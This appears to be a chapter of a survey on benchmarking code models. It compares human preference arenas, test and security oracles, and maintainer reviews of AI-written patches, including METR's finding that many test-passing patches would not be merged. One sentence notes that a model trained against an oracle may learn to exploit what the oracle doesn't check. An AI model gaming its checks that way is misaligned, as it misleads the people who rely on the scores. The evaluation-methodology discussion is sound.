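An arena is a service in which users see two anonymous models' answers to their own request and vote for one. It keeps collecting votes from whoever uses it, so the labels don't depend on one recruited team. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, put an arena inside Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code. It works as follows:

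1. While the user types, the extension requests a completion from each of two models.
2. It waits for both, so that the faster model has no advantage, and shows them one above the other in random order.
3. The user presses Tab to insert the upper completion or Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, which counts as a vote. A user who wants neither just keeps typing.

In three months, 1,642 Copilot Arena users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension had served more than 4.5 million suggestions, so well under 1% led to a vote. Users became less likely to choose either completion the longer they waited, so Chi and colleagues favoured faster combinations of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The median voter took seven seconds to choose. The developers judging for CodePrefBench averaged 7.8 minutes, but they were comparing whole programs rather than completions, which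 are usually short.

To turn votes into a ranking, arenas commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. Each model i has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

A model whose strength is 0.5 higher than another's should win about 62% of their contests. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the votes, so it doesn't need users to agree.

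Copilot Arena's ranking of ten models by human votes had almost no correlation with three automatic benchmarks (between −0.15 and 0.10), but a correlation of 0.62 with the coding votes of Chatbot Arena, a general chat arena. Chi and colleagues conclude that human votes capture something that automatic benchmarks miss. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. With ten models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and none of these reaches that level. The rankings may also differ partly because the tasks do, and not just because the standards do. The automatic benchmarks mostly contain self-contained problems, while only 18% of Copilot Arena's requests were about algorithm design.

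Their own data also show that the ranking depends on which tasks users bring, even in a large arena. When they compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithm problems, the win rates between models changed substantially in 28 of 90 possible cases. Comparing Python with all other languages produced only 6 such changes.

In *BigCodeArena*, users run both programs before they vote, and they can edit the code and run it again. They can vote that the first is better, the second is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Over five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses, and 15 volunteer experts also contributed. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run.

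They then asked language models to predict the votes, with and without the output or screenshots that running the programs had produced. There were three possible answers, since they merged "tie" and "both bad", so guessing would give about 33%:

| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
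| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Most judges improved, and the gains were largest for diagrams and games, which have visual output. The results therefore help judges predict the votes of people who saw them. The study had no group of voters who read only the code, so it can't show whether seeing the results made people judge better. A good-looking screen can also win votes for a poorly written program. Running E and F would settle the novice's doubt about whether E works, but not the disagreement between the maintainer and the contest programmer.

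Arenas are also limited as a source of pair labels because each user brings their own request, so each pair normally gets only one vote. Thousands of votes, pooled by model, can still give a stable ranking of the models, even if many individual votes are careless. But when a benchmark reuses these votes as pair labels, as *BigCodeArena*'s reward-model benchmark does, each label is one person's choice, which is weaker evidence about that pair than a unanimous vote by three developers.

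*CodeArena* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 397 prompts that people selected from real users' questions, in 40 categories and 44 programming languages. A language model scores the answers, although the name might suggest that people vote on them. The scores therefore reflect that model's preferences, including any preference for long explanations.

### Keeping the split as a label

Instead of dropping a contested pair, a benchmark can store the share of voters who chose each program. The judge then has to give a probability p that a voter will prefer F, not just name a winner. One suitable penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if a voter chose F and 0 if the voter chose E. If a share q of voters prefers F, the average penalty is

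q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the judge, so the average penalty is lowest when p = q. If two thirds of voters prefer F, a judge who answers 2/3 averages a penalty of 0.22, while one who is certain of F averages 0.33. Both judges would get the same ordinary accuracy score.

Reward models can also learn to represent disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on all the individual annotations to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that people will probably disagree. The model was better than standard reward models at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

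Proportional labels need many votes to be precise. If two thirds of all developers prefer F, the standard error of the measured share is 27 percentage points with three votes and still 7 points with fifty. At CodePrefBench's 7.8 minutes per judgment, fifty votes would take six and a half hours for each pair. Proportional labels therefore suit quick comparisons with many voters, or a small number of carefully chosen pairs.

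The shares also have to be compared pair by pair. Mokhova and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's ratings had nearly the same overall distribution as the experts' ratings, especially on readability. Yet its rating of a pair differed from the experts' mean by an average of 1.85 points on a five-point scale. A benchmark that compared only the overall shares would have given the model an excellent score, even though it often gave its ratings to the wrong programs.

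### Turning a taste into an instruction

Some disagreements go away if the person who wants the program states a preference in advance. There is no single answer to whether E or F is better, but if the person asks for a docstring, a script can check which program has one. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, built a set of 30 such instructions, each with a check that returns pass or fail. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a tool that checks Python style, added some instructions about documentation outside the code, and removed those that were overlapping, narrow or easy. The remaining instructions include keeping lines under a given length, limiting the number of branches per function, and writing docstrings in a particular format.

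A language model then chose five relevant, compatible instructions for each of 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models with the existing unit tests and the new checks. When given all five instructions at once, the best model followed every one on 47% of the practical tasks and 41% of the contest problems. The instructions weren't supposed to affect correctness, but on the practical tasks they reduced the share of correct programs by about 6% on average, and by about 9% when given one at a time.

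To see whether these scores predict human preference, the researchers used ratings from LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, based on more than 800,000 votes on coding requests. Let Func be the share of tasks a model solves without added instructions, and IF the share on which it follows a single added instruction. The combined score is

α × IF + (1 − α) × Func.

On the practical tasks, Claude 4 Opus has an IF of 88.8 and a Func of 51.1, while o4-mini has 84.8 and 52.3. With a weight of 0.4 on IF (α = 0.4), Opus has a combined score of 66.1 and o4-mini 65.3, so Opus leads although it solves slightly fewer tasks. The combined score fitted the LMArena ratings better than either part alone. On the practical tasks, the best weight on IF was 0.4 for ordinary correlation and 0.7 for rank correlation. The ratings are adjusted for the style of the answers, but the conclusion was the same without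 the adjustment.

A mixture with an adjustable weight can never fit worse than either part alone, because α can be 0 or 1, but the researchers report that it fits clearly better. They also claim that users care more about instructions in practical work and more about correctness in contest problems. This claim has less support, because they compared both benchmarks with the same LMArena ratings and didn't separate the votes by type of task. The seven leading models all solved between 46% and 53% of the practical tasks, but between 64% and 85% of the contest problems. A simpler explanation is therefore that the models' correctness scores on the practical tasks were too close together to rank them well, whatever users care about.

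SWE-IF's comparison with human votes is also between models rather than individual programs. It shows that models which follow style instructions tend to win votes, perhaps because they are better at following requests in general. It doesn't show that voters prefer the program with shorter lines or fewer branches, and it gives no accuracy on individual pairs. SWE-IF therefore can't replace the votes on CodePrefBench's 145 pairs.

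Choosing the instruction is still a matter of taste. A docstring requirement favours F, while a limit of two branches per function favours E, since F has two loops and a condition. Neither requirement addresses the maintainer's worry that a colleague will later change the input without understanding why E works. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that maintainability, elegance and interface design are beyond their checks.

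Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of real preference any such list leaves out. For software, they used decisions people had already made, such as which answers won votes on Stack Overflow and which proposed changes a project accepted. They compared three ways of predicting these decisions: programs that measure the text, those programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and a model trained directly on the texts and the decisions. For coding overall, they conclude that at least 85% of the shared preference can be put into words. On individual software tasks, the part that only the trained model could predict ranged from 8% to 28%.

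Some of the trained model's lead might come from irrelevant clues in the texts, although the researchers tried to remove these and to allow for criteria they hadn't found. Across all the fields they studied, the unexplained part was largest for community votes and grew with the number of people judging, so crowd votes may be harder to replace with written criteria than the choices of a few experts. They also found that giving more weight to the written criteria made a model lose more of the unwritten part. Training a model only on checkable instructions may therefore move it away from preferences nobody has managed to write down.

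## The argument for preferring automatic oracles to human labels

Votes can repeat a shared mistake and hide real disagreement, but that doesn't prove that an oracle would do better. The positive case starts from a remark by Liu and colleagues that developers' tastes add noise to judgements of code "whose quality could otherwise be concretely defined and measured". In full, the argument has four premises:

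1. The criterion has a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's vote.
2. The oracle measures that criterion.
3. People judge the criterion less accurately than the oracle, or at greater cost.
4. Users need a separate verdict on each criterion, not one verdict on the whole program.

If all four hold, a benchmark maker who has an oracle for a criterion should use it instead of asking people. The argument doesn't cover general preference, which has no oracle.

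### Definitions that leave blanks

A program is correct if it gives the required output for every input the task allows. It is more efficient than another if it takes less time on a given workload, and it is secure if no attacker of a stated kind can use it to do a stated kind of harm. None of these definitions depends on a vote, but people still have to choose the workload, describe the attacker, and decide which of the allowed inputs to test.

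These choices can decide the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied coding agents' fixes for performance problems. In a pilot, an AI agent re-ran some of the fixes that maintainers had rejected, and the claimed improvement did not appear in more than half. But most of those failures came from workloads the AI agent had made up, so a failure could mean either that the fix was bad or that the workload differed from the one the fix was meant for.

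Choosing a workload is a human judgement, but the benchmark maker can choose once, in writing, and apply the same workload to every program for the task. Anyone who thinks the workload is unrealistic can substitute another and rerun the comparison. By contrast, when three developers vote on which of two programs is faster, each may imagine a different workload, and the votes don't record which.

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) raise a different difficulty in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They class correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor design) as preferences with an objectively verifiable best solution, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness as preferences without one. They put efficiency in the second group because a faster program may exist that nobody has found.

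That is true, but labeling which of two programs is faster doesn't require knowing the fastest possible program, because timing both is enough. Yin and colleagues make such comparisons themselves, adding a faster and a slower program to each of their efficiency examples to track how training changes a model.

Efficiency is one of the easier criteria for comparing two programs, because on a fixed workload either one takes less time or they tie. Two programs may have no clear order on security if one leaks passwords and the other lets an attacker crash the server. Programs that fail on different inputs can't be ranked on correctness until someone decides how much each input matters. CodePrefBench avoids this problem by always pairing a wrong program with one that is supposed to be right.

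Yin and colleagues also treat any program that passes all the tests as an optimal solution for correctness. This assumes that the tests measure correctness, which is a stronger claim than saying that correctness has a definition.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice checked what tests measure by asking reviewers whether they would accept code that passes them.

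For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the original developers had written. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of problem:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
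|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

On core functionality, the reviewers and the tests agreed about 14 of the 15 changes. The other problems were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed. Only four changes passed, so each one shifts the rate for that group by 25 percentage points, and the exact rates mean little. But the pattern makes sense, since nobody wrote those tests to check documentation. METR estimated that the passing changes needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

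The second study is larger and used real maintainers. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 patches by five AI models. All but 31 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, without knowing which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%.

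After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or four in ten of those that passed. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

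The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because they could not respond to review comments as a human contributor would. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening, but these signs disappeared when it counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

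The reasons for rejection matter more to the argument about oracles than the size of the gap. Maintainers could reject a patch for wrong core functionality, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality. A rejection for broken functionality counts against the tests as a measure of correctness, but a rejection for long-winded code doesn't, because a "correct" label doesn't cover style. METR found both kinds of rejection among patches that had passed, and GPT-5 had notably more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models.

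Merge decisions can also depend on who wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed all automatic checks. For refactoring, which restructures code but shouldn't change its behavior, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers didn't know who wrote the code, which should have reduced this effect, though they may sometimes have guessed.

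### From accepting a patch to choosing between two

METR's gap concerns single patches. A pair label is a weaker claim, only that the program that passed is better than the one that failed. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one of those tasks.

Suppose that maintainers accept 40% of passing patches and 4% of failing ones, and that the two decisions are independent. Given one patch of each kind, they would accept only the passing one 38% of the time and only the failing one 2% of the time. In the other 60% of pairs, they would accept both or, more often, reject both. When they accept only one patch, they agree with the tests about 94% of the time.

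The 4% is uncertain because it comes from one task in 27, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. That rate would reduce the 94% to 74%. Over-narrow tests may well be more common than METR's sample suggests. OpenAI found many of them in its own audits, and says developers write such tests to validate one specific change rather than to define what every solution must do. The test result still seems to be a decent guide to which of two patches is better, but a poor guide to whether either is good enough to merge.

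Stricter tests don't necessarily measure correctness better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used the stricter SWE-ABS tests to label 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They then rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11. They changed eight from wrong to correct, mostly because the test required a detail such as the name of a helper function, and three from correct to wrong because the patches fail on an input that no test had covered.

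That left 55 wrong patches. For 32 of these, the task description may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. The strict tests may therefore partly measure how closely a patch follows the developers' fix. Such gaps matter even more in training, because a model trained against an oracle may learn to exploit what the oracle doesn't check.

### What the developers got right

The main evidence that people judge worse than oracles comes from Liu and colleagues' study, in which developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. They were "very highly" confident more often about security (19% of the time) than about efficiency (11%), although they scored much lower on security.

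The security score understates how often the developers agreed with the analyser when they preferred one program. They called 153 of the 207 pairs equally secure, and half credit for these ties supplies 37.0 of the score's 59.7 points. On the other 54 pairs, they chose the same program as the analyser 47 times (87%) and the opposite program seven times.

The developers went wrong by seeing no difference between the programs rather than by choosing the vulnerable one. Liu and colleagues suggest that general programmers lack the specialist knowledge to judge security. Alternatively, the differences in many of the pairs may not matter, as when two programs use different hash functions only to check for accidental data corruption. A separate panel of security specialists could have distinguished between these explanations, but the study did not include one.

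Ties also distort the comparison on efficiency. Mistral Large 2, the best model of 2024 on that criterion, scored 81.2%, six points more than the developers. But the developers called about a tenth of the pairs equal, while the model almost always picked one program. Counting only the pairs each decided, the developers were right 78% of the time and the model about 81%. The 78% slightly overstates the developers' accuracy, since they could leave out the hardest pairs, but part of the six-point gap still comes from the model guessing rather than declaring a tie.

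On correctness, the developers beat every model tested in 2024, leading the best one by 16 points. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers' notes suggest that they were more confident about correctness partly because they could test programs by hand. If some of them did, the human score partly reflects running the programs, while the models had only the text.

People do much worse on some reading tasks. The 86 programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share, but an incorrect postcondition keeps duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it requires [1, 1] and rejects the right answer, [1]. Running the postcondition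 on that input exposes the mistake.

Maintainers can also be poor judges of speed. *Merged, Not Measured* benchmarked 30 performance fixes that maintainers had accepted. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. The tests that came with the fixes were little help, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the unfixed code. A maintainer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a program became faster, although maintainers can have other reasons to merge a fix.

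### People against newer models

The 2024 comparison between people and models is out of date. On the code-generation pairs in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.0%. Those pairs are harder than CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.8%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could plausibly match the developers' 84.9% on CodePrefBench. This is an inference across two benchmarks, because Jiang and colleagues tested no people. Today's models are stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

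A strong reviewing model isn't a substitute for a good test. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models from late 2026 review the 90 Django patches, and let them run the code and write their own tests. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 5.5 49% and Haiku 5.5 51%. The wrong patches had already passed one set of tests, so they were unusually hard to catch.

Mittal and colleagues found that in early 2026 a majority of annotators still predicted another developer's preference better than the best model did, by 12 to 22 percentage points depending on the setting. The human samples were small, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the result suggests that human labels are worth paying for when the criterion is preference.

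### When an oracle is cheaper

In Liu and colleagues' study, three developers spent a total of 23.4 minutes judging each pair, at a cost of about $6.10. Each developer took an average of 6.8 minutes to judge correctness and about nine to judge efficiency or security. A judgment from Llama-3.1-405B cost about six cents, roughly a hundredth as much as the three human judgments.

Running an existing test or scanner on one more program costs very little, but somebody has to build it first. Since 23.4 minutes is 0.39 hours, an oracle saves human time once the number of pairs exceeds

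hours of setup / 0.39.

An exploit-test environment that takes four hours to prepare saves time over asking developers only after about ten pairs. CASE-Bench ran its attack tests on about 200 working programs per task, so the preparation time per program was small. CodePrefBench avoided most of the setup work by building on earlier benchmarks.

### Agreement doesn't show who is right

Liu and colleagues' percentages measure how often the developers agreed with the oracles. If the developers' votes were treated as correct, 59.7% would be the static analyser's score instead of theirs.

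Suppose that one program in each pair really is better, that a share e of the oracle's labels is wrong, and that people choose wrongly on a share h of pairs. If the two kinds of error are independent,

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − h) + eh.

The developers agreed with the labels on 93% of the correctness pairs they decided. This would happen if the labels were perfect and the developers were wrong 7% of the time, if the developers were perfect and 7% of the labels were wrong, or if each had an error rate of about 3.6%.

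The claim that people judge worse therefore depends on the claim that the oracle measures the right thing, and the developers' scores can't be evidence for both. Settling who is right takes evidence from outside the comparison, which is easier to get for some criteria than for others. For correctness, anyone can take the input on which a program failed and check the output against the instruction. For efficiency, a researcher can time both programs. For security, the best evidence would be a successful attack. CodePrefBench doesn't include any, so its data can't show whether the developers or the analyser were right about the seven pairs on which they chose opposite programs.

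The same uncertainty affects studies of real projects. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactorings it examined. Some of the merged changes triggered new security warnings from Bandit, with no visible discussion of security. The maintainers may have missed real weaknesses or known that the warnings were harmless.

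Shen and colleagues explain that it is a mistake to recheck only the cases where people and the oracle disagree, because those corrections can only move labels towards the reviewer and so raise the reviewer's measured accuracy. They rechecked all 90 labels instead. A recheck of CodePrefBench's security pairs should likewise include the 47 on which developers and the analyser agreed, because both might have reacted to the same suspicious function name.

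Label quality can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. Shen and colleagues found that Opus and Haiku accepted significantly fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. When they left out the 32 patches whose tests may be too strict, the evidence no longer supported that result for either model.

### When the criteria conflict

Separate verdicts can reveal things that a single score hides. *RLPF* (2026) trained a model to write fast code and compared different rewards. The figures below are consistent with one another if "faster" means faster than the baseline program:

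| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and faster | Correct but not faster, among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| Run time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 16.4% |

The two rewards tied on the share of programs that were both correct and faster. One led to more correct programs, while the other led to fewer, but a larger share of those were faster. A developer who needs any working program would choose differently from one who can discard failures and keep the fast programs.

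But somebody who has to choose one program to install needs to combine the verdicts. Suppose Program G takes one second but lets an attacker read users' files, and Program H takes three seconds but resists the attack. G is better on efficiency and H on security, and more measurement won't show which is better overall.

A weighted score can produce an answer. Say that G scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.2 for security, H scores 0.4 and 0.9, and efficiency has weight w. Then G wins if

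0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w),

which means w must be above 0.58. Someone has to choose w, and someone also has to decide how seconds and security holes turn into numbers between 0 and 1.

Counting how many criteria each program wins seems to avoid weights, but it treats all criteria as equally important and can go in circles:

| | Efficiency | Security | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
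| Program Y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Program Z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Program X beats program Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats program Z on two, and Z beats X on two. This is Condorcet's paradox, better known from elections, with criteria in place of voters. A pair can be judged without weighting the criteria only if one program is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

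### Requiring correctness first

A common compromise, called gating, is to discard every program that fails the tests and compare only the rest. This prevents absurd results, such as an empty program winning on both speed and security.

*SecCodePRM* (2026) uses safe@k, which counts a program only if it is both correct and secure. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a similar measure, func-sec@1. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, lists several benchmarks that test the same programs for both security and correctness, including SecRepoBench, SusVibes and RealSec-bench. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a score for speed that ranks a program's run time only among correct submissions and combines that rank with a correctness component that gives more credit for difficult problems.

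If G and H both pass the tests, gating on the tests does not determine which is better. A second gate for security would favour H. H is a sensible choice for a public website, but it may be needlessly slow for a script that one person runs on her own files.

Putting correctness first is also a weighting, and an extreme one, because it ranks a program that fails on one rare input below a program that passes every test but takes a hundred times as long. That ranking is right for a payment system, but perhaps not for a quick analysis in which the rare input never occurs. Gating on correctness also makes test errors more harmful, because an overly narrow test removes a good program from the comparison.

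An overall human vote also depends on weights, but nobody can see them. Mittal and colleagues found that these weights differ between settings, and between people and models. When completing code in an editor, developers cared more about clarity than the judging models did, and less about whether the code looked functionally complete. In one editing example, the developer preferred the answer with more comments and less protection against errors, while the model preferred the other answer. A single "better" label fixes the weights of whoever voted, whereas separate labels let each user apply different weights to the same results.

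### The conclusion that survives

An oracle's label is preferable to a vote on the same criterion if the oracle's maker has stated the inputs, workload or attack and has shown that the check accepts programs known to be good and rejects programs known to be bad. Carefully checked test suites for small tasks come close to this standard, as do attacks validated on vulnerable and repaired code. Instruction counts meet it for the narrower claim that one program does less work on a stated input. A scan that reports no problems in a rewritten program doesn't meet it, even if the scan is easy to run and repeatable.

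This conclusion applies to each criterion separately. The people who will use the program still have to decide whether G's speed is worth its security hole.
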